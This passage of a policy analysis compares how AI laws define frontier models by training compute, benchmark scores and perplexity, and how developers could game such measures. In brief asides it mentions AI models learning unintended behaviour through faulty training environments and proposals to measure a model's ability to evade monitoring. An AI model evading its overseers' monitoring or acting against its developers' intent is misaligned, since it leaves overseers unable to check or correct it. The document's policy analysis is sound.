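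| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024 (3.8 x 10^25) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New model equal to a 10^26 model of today (1.1 x 10^25) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New model with as much compute as today's largest (5 x 10^26) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| New leading model (1.25 x 10^28) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The third model is the most troubling because the moving threshold would exempt it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, this model will be as capable as one that would take 4.5 x 10^27 FLOP to train today, nine times the compute of the largest known run.

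A formula also makes planning harder, since a developer may not know what the threshold will be when its model is finished. Companies could influence the threshold by announcing or concealing a large run. The threshold could also stall if training runs stop growing while models keep improving. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a 10^27 run would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many of them for customers and experiments.

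Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released. A law could use this definition and keep covering a model after others overtake it, but it would not cover new models that reach the same capability with less compute.

The choice depends on the law's purpose. A moving threshold suits a regulator that wants to study the newest abilities with a small staff. If the aim is to cover every model that could help build a weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, unless society's defences improve just as quickly. If efficiency triples each year, the EU's threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 x 10^24 in two years, which would cover many old and harmless models.

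Erben and colleagues advise raising the compute threshold and relying on the European Commission to designate smaller models that are dangerous. Raising the threshold is therefore safer in the EU than in California, New York, Illinois or South Korea, where no authority can designate a model below it. If those jurisdictions raised their thresholds, models below the new ones would escape the special duties, however dangerous they were.

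## Benchmark scores and perplexity as measures for a legal threshold

Compute thresholds may already be missing some of the most advanced models. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article on a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less, although some of them advanced the frontier. The models below 10^26 operations would apparently not count as frontier models in California, New York or Illinois.

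A legislature could respond by lowering the threshold or by measuring capability itself. Researchers writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed a way to measure capability with benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

### A score from four benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed their method for the EU's legal test of systemic risk. A regulator chooses several benchmarks, runs a wide range of models on them, combines each model's results into one number, and draws the line at a model it considers borderline. Their worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks:

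- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond: questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5: the hardest problems in a well-known maths benchmark
- HumanEval: short programming tasks

For actual use, they would add parts of two benchmarks for AI agents, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench.

The regulator first standardizes each model's score on a benchmark by subtracting the average score of all the models and dividing the result by a measure of how widely their scores vary. This keeps a benchmark with widely scattered scores from dominating the overall result.

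Principal component analysis then combines the scores into a single number. With two benchmarks, each model would be a dot on a chart, with its maths score on one axis and its programming score on the other. Models that are good at maths tend to be good at programming, so the dots would form a long, sloping cloud. The analysis finds the line that runs lengthwise through the cloud, which is the direction in which the models differ most. A model's position along this line is its first principal component, which replaces the two scores. With four benchmarks the chart has four dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

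In the study's data, this number captures 69 percent of the variation between models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The remaining 31 percent includes whatever a model is unusually good or bad at. The calculation simplifies to a formula, with each benchmark score written as a fraction of the maximum:

score = 2.60 x MMLU-Pro + 3.27 x GPQA-diamond + 2.30 x MATH-level-5 + 1.98 x HumanEval − 5.25

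A score of zero is the average for the 33 models. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it varied least. After standardization, the four benchmarks count almost equally.

Hobbhahn and colleagues draw the line at OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. An invented model that gets 66 percent on MMLU-Pro, 42 on GPQA-diamond, 50 on MATH-level-5 and 85 on HumanEval falls below it:

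2.60 x 0.66 + 3.27 x 0.42 + 2.30 x 0.50 + 1.98 x 0.85 − 5.25 ≈ 0.67

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Weaker invented model | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o (the line) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
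| Stronger invented model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.41 |
| Perfect scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.90 |

This test can reverse the result of a compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train but falls below the test's cutoff. DeepSeek's V3 is well above the cutoff, though it took only about a third of the EU's threshold to train. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

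Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that averages the four scores. In their data, the same nine models equal or beat GPT-4o under both versions. The average is probably the better choice for a law, because a company or a judge can check it without statistical analysis.

### How reliable the line is

The choice of reference model affects the result much more than the choice of formula. Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities if the threshold is set at GPT-4o, but only two do if it is set at o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released four months later. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice, consider o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic for July 2025, and leave the decision to the regulator. Their method therefore ranks models but doesn't determine how many count as "the most advanced", which the AI Act also leaves open.

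The ranking is fairly stable. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to the scores, typically of about 5 percentage points, and compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.91, so 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Removing any one benchmark had a similar effect. Removing two at a time lowered tau to between 0.80 and 0.88.

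A stable ranking is not enough for a legal threshold, because small errors matter near the line. Mistral Large scores 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above the line. Hobbhahn and colleagues average three runs of this benchmark to reduce chance variation, but a regulator would be wise to treat models this close to the line as undecided and test them further.

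Mistakes in testing can have much larger effects. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best open-weight models of its time, scored −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. A regulator that used this result without checking it would have exempted the model. Llama 2 7B supposedly solved 73 percent of the hardest maths problems but only 8 percent of MMLU-Pro, which is almost certainly another error. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the data as a proof of concept with many known failures.

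### Testing in steps

To spare providers of weak models the cost of every test, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest three steps, with illustrative cut-offs:

1. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests.
2. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40 and 45 percent.
3. Models that pass take the remaining benchmarks, and the regulator calculates the full score.

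The weaker invented model narrowly passes the first two steps, so it has to take every test, and it ends up below the threshold. This costs its provider some money but does no other harm. Wrongly exempting a capable model is more serious. A model built mainly for science, maths and programming might get 60 percent on MMLU-Pro but 80, 90 and 95 percent on the other three tests. Its full score would be 2.88, almost three times GPT-4o's, but the first step would exempt it. A regulator could avoid this by reserving the right to demand the full set of tests.

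Running even the full set of benchmarks would cost little compared with training a large model. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. But like other capability tests, the benchmarks come too late for duties that begin before training.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In their data from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini already solved 97 percent of HumanEval and 95 percent of MATH-level-5. Its overall score was 3.11, and the highest possible score is 4.90. About three fifths of that gap comes from GPQA-diamond, where some questions may have wrong answers in the key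 or no answer.

Benchmarks for agents have also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 percent on a benchmark for reproducing research results in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, found a length of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to the most its tasks can measure.

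Saturation is harmless if the threshold is fixed and low. A model that scores 4.7 is clearly more capable than GPT-4o, even if nobody can tell whether it is better than one that scores 4.8. But the EU's standard rises with the most advanced models, so the threshold would have to move up into the range where scores no longer distinguish models. Gaining two percentage points on all four benchmarks adds only 0.2 to the score, and errors in the answer key could account for that much.

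Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend updating the benchmarks, the line and the testing instructions every six months. This would be demanding for a regulator. If the EU wrote the formula into Article 51, every update would need a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to reject. Changing the benchmarks would also change the formula, so the regulator would have to retest older models before comparing them with new ones.

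*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents a method that can avoid much of this retesting. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the results. A school could compare pupils who sat different exams in the same way, as long as enough pupils had sat both. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can replace old benchmarks with new ones while keeping the same scale.

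Scores on the index still have sizeable margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score rises by about 16.6 points a year, so the range covers roughly five months of progress. A law could use the index to tell a new model from one released a year earlier, but often not from one released within a few months of it.

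The gap between two scores is also hard to interpret. The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. This matters little for a fixed threshold, which only requires models to be in the right order. It would matter more for a limit on how fast capability may rise, which California's SB 27 might allow, because the same number of points could represent a small improvement one year and a large one the next.

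### Deliberate underperformance

Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer could get a low score on purpose. It could train the model to do worse on the benchmarks, or it could test a capable model badly, for example by giving an agent poor tools.

They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect it. They would also prescribe the testing procedure in detail. If the regulator got much better results than the developer with the same method, the regulator's results would take precedence.

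Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to deter cheating, since customers may take a low score to mean a poor product. This should discourage a developer from making its model look much worse than it is. This argument is less convincing near the threshold, where a model that scores 1.05 could escape the law by getting four more GPQA-diamond questions wrong. Few customers would notice, and the developer could still advertise good results on other benchmarks.

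Secret questions would make such cheating harder, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator use them. But they also want public benchmarks so that providers can assess their own models. A regulator could let providers use the public questions and run the secret ones itself whenever a result is close to the threshold or looks suspicious.

### What perplexity measures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. In the example in *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, a model reads a short sentence and gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

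1 / (0.5 x 0.3 x 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 3.2

The model is therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would have a perplexity of 2.0, and one that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.17 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

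Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers and a basis for shared safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers would agree on capability limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would be voluntary for now.

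OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts this loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next major step in capability at 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki prefers perplexity to benchmarks because he thinks developers can interpret benchmark results in different ways and game them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). Perplexity can also distinguish between leading models that all pass the same test, because a better model still predicts text slightly better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who considers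 perplexity a much better guide than compute for pacing AI development, since much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

His first objection is that loss misses the abilities a model gains after it has learned to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, such as a correct proof or a working program. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 even has a lower loss than o3 but a lower index score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through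 the more capable o3. (Anthropic's index uses many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.)

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve when perplexity stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If a limit had held perplexity constant for two years, the best models might have gained about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of about a third to three quarters of the current speed. That slowdown might be worthwhile, but it would not put a limit on capability. Ivanov also doubts that the result holds for the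 leading closed models, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure at almost no cost, by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, even if it is brilliant at everything else. A regulator would notice this but might miss subtler versions.

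Reputation would also deter developers less from raising a model's perplexity than from cheating on benchmarks, because customers use the finished model and have little reason to care how well an earlier version predicted OpenAI's code. Pachocki is right that developers can game benchmarks, but under a legal limit a developer would probably find it easier to hide a model's ability by raising its perplexity than by lowering its benchmark scores.

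The third objection is that a limit on loss would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because it can teach models to behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Nobody has tested how companies would respond to such a limit, but the large gains from reinforcement learning so far make the objection plausible.

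Kaplan's first and third objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests using outside evaluators, some working inside the companies, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter gaming. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's proposal did not mention outside checks.

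### Comparing perplexity between companies

A legal limit would also require one scale for all companies, which does not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so a loss of 0.75 at one company does not mean the same as 0.75 at the other. Mowshowitz adds that differences in training data and in how models divide text into tokens affect the result.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. In the earlier example, the model gave the three words a combined probability of 0.03 and had a perplexity of 3.2. If another model split the same text into two longer tokens and gave it the same combined probability, its perplexity would be 1 / 0.03^(1/2), or about 5.8, although it predicted the text equally well.

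A regulator could solve much of this by using the same text for every company and calculating loss per character instead of per token. Ivanov corrected for tokenization in his study and found that his main result changed little whether he used code, web pages or other text. But the regulator would need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies often do not release that version. It would also have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would predict it almost perfectly.

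Even with a common scale, it would be hard to predict when models would reach a given limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of 13 OpenAI models for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

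The relation between loss and general capability has also changed over time. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although its models improved greatly through reasoning and other later training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss began to fall much faster in 2026, while two indices of general capability stayed on their earlier trend. To explain this gap, METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use additional output to work through a problem. A regulator looking only at loss could have misjudged the pace of progress in both periods.

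*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. A cautious model gives the right answer a probability of 70 percent eight times and 30 percent twice, so it gets eight right. An overconfident model gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent nine times and 0.01 percent once, so it gets nine right. The overconfident model is more accurate but has the worse perplexity, 2.5 compared with 1.7. A law that restricted models below a set perplexity would therefore restrict the less accurate model first.

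### Tests for specific dangers

A benchmark score or a loss figure measures a model's general ability, which is roughly what the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities covers. It does not show whether the model can help build a weapon or break into a power grid. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in Mowshowitz's article that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss before OpenAI published its data.

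In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that high capability is not the same as high risk. A model with mediocre scores on general benchmarks can still give useful help with a cyberattack, so testers have to look for that ability directly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt the main steps of an attack in a simulation, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. Suppose 9 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 18 of 30 with it. The model seems to double their chances, but with so few people the true increase could be from about 6 to 54 percentage points. A larger trial would be more precise but slower and more expensive, while MMLU-Pro needs no volunteers.

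The available tests cover the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice very unevenly. Vanschoren considers tests of hacking ability quite mature, while several groups are still developing tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Loss of control has been the largest gap in widely used benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used a language model to sort about 195,000 benchmark questions by the abilities and tendencies relevant to the AI Act, and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers have their own tests for some of these abilities, but the tests differ between companies, so a regulator cannot easily base a common threshold on them.

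Many safety benchmarks also measure something other than ability. AI Luminate, for example, tests whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help in 12 areas of risk. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses would do well, so the result is useful for judging safeguards but misleading for a capability threshold. Vanschoren adds that language models wrote many existing safety tests, which can make the tests unreliable, and that fixed tests can miss unexpected dangers. He therefore also wants human experts to attack the models.

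To limit the cost, Vanschoren proposes using a general capability score to decide which models need the more expensive safety tests. Models intended for high-risk fields would need the tests whatever their score. This requirement could catch specialized models that do badly on general benchmarks, such as the virus-design model that SB 1047's benchmark comparison would probably have missed. But it relies on the developer's stated purpose for the model, so it could miss dangerous abilities that the developer did not intend or disclose.

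## The laws compared, and how a capability threshold can be drafted

Of the enacted laws described so far, only the EU's AI Act makes capability the main legal test for which models it covers. The table compares it with the other laws and the main bills.

| Law or bill | Risk | Scope test | Who is covered | Role of capability | Who can change the scope test | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
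| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm specific to high-impact capabilities | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Legal test of scope | European Commission, within limits | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Broad and serious effect on life, safety or rights | 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and serious risk | Businesses that provide AI | Part of scope, but without a measure | Government, by decree | In force, with a grace period on fines |
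| California's SB 53 | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers write their own thresholds | Legislature | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | Legislature | In force from January 2027 |
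| Brazil's Bill 2338 | Significant harm to fundamental rights | No numerical threshold | Developers of general-purpose and generative systems | None | Unclear | Passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber |
| FRONTIER Act | As in California, plus help with cyber weapons | Over 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers, with more duties as revenue and spending rise | Developers write thresholds under federal minimum rules | Commerce Department, upwards only | In House committees |
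| California's AB 1 | As in SB 53, plus self-improvement | Over 10^25 FLOP | Frontier developers, with more duties above $100 million in research spending | Separate definition, with an unclear role | Presumably the legislature | Introduced |
| California's SB 27 | Loss of human control | A model over 10^25 FLOP and over $1 billion in research spending | The largest developers | A state office could later limit its growth | Presumably the legislature | Introduced |
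| California's SB 1047 | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers of covered models | Limit on release | State agency, for the compute figure | Vetoed in 2024 |

### Five models under four laws

Five invented models show how differently the tests work. Suppose it is February 2027, when New York's law is in force.

- Flagship: a company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 x 10^26 FLOP and sells it worldwide.
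- Distilled model: a start-up uses a competitor's published answers to train a model with 6 x 10^24 FLOP. It is as good as the best model of a year ago.
- Fine-tuned model: a firm with ten employees downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 x 10^26 FLOP and trains it further with 3 x 10^23. This costs about $420,000 on H100 chips at $2 an hour.
- In-house model: another company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 x 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own work.
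- Weak model: a company trains a model with 2 x 10^25 FLOP on poor data, and it scores far below the leaders.

| Model | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Distilled model | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuned model | Small firm probably exempt | Small firm probably exempt | Small firm probably exempt | Possibly |
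| In-house model | Depends on its use | Yes | Only with a link to the state | Probably not |
| Weak model | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | No | No | No |

The flagship is the easy case, although South Korea's ministry would still have to find that it could have a broad and serious effect.

The distilled model is far below 10^26 FLOP, which exempts it everywhere but in the EU. The European Commission can designate a model of any size if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which have had a year to improve. A definition with a time limit would give a clearer answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts models and systems as frontier AI if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the distilled model just qualifies. The Frontier Model Forum's definition requires a model to outperform every other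 model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The distilled model only equals one of them, so it does not qualify.

The fine-tuned model falls into a gap in the US state laws, which arises when one company further trains another's model. Under SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the new version is a frontier model, but the small firm used a thousandth of the original compute and is probably not a frontier developer, so possibly nobody is responsible for the changes. In the EU, the firm's compute is far below the one-third criterion for modifiers. South Korea may be the exception, because its threshold is cumulative and its Act also covers companies that deploy other companies' AI.

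California's law covers the in-house model most clearly, although the developer does not have to produce a transparency report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a link to the state, and a New York office whose staff use the model would probably be enough. In the EU, coverage depends on whether the model's work is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. South Korea's Act covers only businesses that provide AI, which this company does not do.

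Only EU law covers the weak model. The model's provider has a good case for rebuttal but must meet the extra duties until the Commission accepts its case.

A capability test could reverse the results for the distilled model and the weak one. But it would reliably cover the distilled model only if the law set a fixed level of ability instead of comparing models with the most capable ones at the time.

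### Five ways to write a capability threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act already contains a capability threshold, and President Biden's 2023 executive order had one too. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order covered large models that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. A model counted even if its safeguards blocked such requests. The Commerce Department was to turn this definition into technical conditions, and the order used a compute threshold until it did.

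Both texts describe capability in words and use compute to make the description workable. Legislators have at least four other methods, each with different weaknesses.

| Method | Can a company know in advance? | Can it work before training? | How does it age? | Main legal weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability definition with a compute presumption | Yes above the compute figure, less so below it | Yes, from planned compute | The definition lasts longer than the figure | Vague below the figure |
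| Designation on listed criteria | Not until the authority decides | Rarely | Well, if the criteria are broad | Unequal treatment or poor reasons |
| Threshold set by a regulator | Yes, once it is published, if the company can predict its score | Only with a measure that companies can forecast | Well, if the regulator can act quickly | Too much delegated power |
| Thresholds written by developers | Yes, for the threshold itself | Partly, through forecasts and early tests | Developers can update them at any time | Promises too vague to enforce |
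| Capability limit | The limit, but not whether the model will pass | No, except as a forecast | Badly, because errors are costly | Vague terms with severe consequences |

### A proposed ballot measure in California

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), the most detailed plan for a threshold set by a regulator, never reached the voters. It proposed a seven-member state commission that would define a "Frontier Capability Threshold", the level at which AI systems pose a material risk of any of five harms: large-scale job losses, threats to safety, loss of human control, damage to democracy, and dangerous concentration of power.

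The commission would have had to make written findings on six factors, including how well AI can replace professional workers, how long it can operate alone, and how much compute it uses. It could then have set the threshold as a test score, a compute figure, a described ability with objective indicators, or a combination of these. It would have had to publish its tests and the threshold before applying them to any company.

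An interim rule would have applied for up to 150 days after the commission started work. A system met it in any of three ways:

- Its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.
- It passed professional exams in at least three of five fields: law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis.
- It could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention.

The exam test could have covered the distilled model regardless of its compute. But the start-up would have been covered only if it also did substantial AI research in California and met at least two of six signs of size, such as more than $1 billion in capital raised or more than 500 AI employees, so a small company with a dangerous model could still have been exempt.

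According to the California Secretary of State, the measure needed 546,651 signatures to qualify for the ballot. On 26 February 2026, about three weeks after the date of the measure's official summary, Hackeling (2026) notified county officials in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* that Oldham had withdrawn it.

### Knowing in advance

Critics of capability thresholds object that companies must be able to tell beforehand whether the law covers them. Compute thresholds are better for this purpose, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a compute rule still has to settle. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved version, lawmakers must decide whether the lost computation counts. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation it does for customers might count as training.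 Two states with the same threshold could settle these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore cover companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget better than it can predict a test score. But the research counts only if it is aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", among other things. A company could dispute which of its projects have that aim, so the wording has some of the same uncertainty as a capability test.

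A compute threshold can move with the largest model and still be known to developers in advance if the law fixes it for a set period. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes such a rule with three-month periods, so the threshold set on 1 January applies until the end of March, even if a competitor announces a larger model in February. Large training runs can last longer than three months, so the law should apply the threshold in force on the day a run begins.

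The ballot measure contained two safeguards that make sense for a capability threshold set by a regulator. A company could ask the commission to determine its status, and a company newly covered by a revised threshold had 90 days to comply. Designation gives companies the least warning. This is a weak objection if a company's duties start only when it learns of the decision, as they normally do in the EU, because the company is then not at fault for failing to predict it.

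Developers know the thresholds they have written, and in the US states compute and revenue determine whether they must write any. A capability limit is harder on developers because a company could spend $420 million on a 3 x 10^26 FLOP training run, at $2 per chip-hour, and then learn that it may not release the model. Pharmaceutical companies accept a similar risk when they pay for trials of a drug that the regulator may reject, but they can find out in advance what evidence the regulator will require. AI developers would need to be able to find this out too.

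### Capability before training

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that some abilities may not be settled until training is complete. They also warn that a law covering only developers whose models have dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

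Under Heim and Koessler's two-step approach, a developer cannot escape the law by not testing, because compute determines who must test and the results determine only which protective measures the developer must take. The developer can still gain from testing badly, so the law also needs rules on how to test and a regulator that can repeat the tests.

Designation and thresholds based on test scores usually come too late to govern a model's training, but they can still govern its release, internal use and further training.

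A capability limit like the one in SB 1047's final version would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack either, because it still allowed evaluation. Rules on secure test environments have to apply before anyone knows what the model can do, so compute or spending is a better trigger for them than capability.

### Tests that age

US export controls on supercomputers show how a technical threshold can fail. In the 1990s, the government defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the figure, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself later became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years.

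The ballot measure had a similar flaw. It would have required a covered company to notify the commission before certain increases in capability. Under the interim criteria, these included a 20 percent improvement on any of four named benchmarks. One of these, HumanEval, was nearly saturated. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97 percent on it, so a successor would have needed an impossible 116 percent to meet the criterion. The HumanEval criterion was therefore useless for the best models from the start, though others, such as a large increase in compute, might still have applied.

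A legislature can reduce the problem by describing the dangerous ability in the statute and letting a regulator choose the test. For example, the statute could refer to "finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help," which will still describe a danger when every current hacking benchmark is obsolete.

The regulator must then be able to change the test quickly. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments, issue a final rule and wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Reaching the final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules usually adds months. Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline. Agencies can also skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip exports to China.

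The ballot measure would have allowed faster revisions. It would have required a review of the definition at least once a year, and within 90 days if AI systems went materially beyond what the definition was written to cover. An emergency revision would have taken effect on publication but expired after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal procedure. This is a good compromise because the regulator can act quickly but must hear objections before making the change permanent.

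Another option is to define frontier models by how little regulators know about them. US law treats chemicals similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and anyone who wants to make an unlisted one needs permission. Under a similar AI law, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its abilities and risks. The weak model would probably leave quickly, which would save everyone effort. But the distilled model might leave too if regulators had already studied last year's best model, and any dangers it posed would remain. This method is better for learning about new abilities than for controlling known ones.

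### Vague terms in court

In the United States, a company can challenge a law as unconstitutionally vague. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a law must give ordinary people a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits, and that vague laws encourage arbitrary enforcement. A phrase like "unreasonable risk" could be challenged on this ground, especially in a capability limit that can keep a product off the market.

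Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, however. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. It also accepted more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal ones. A capability threshold with civil fines and a way to request a ruling should therefore have a fair chance of surviving a vagueness challenge.

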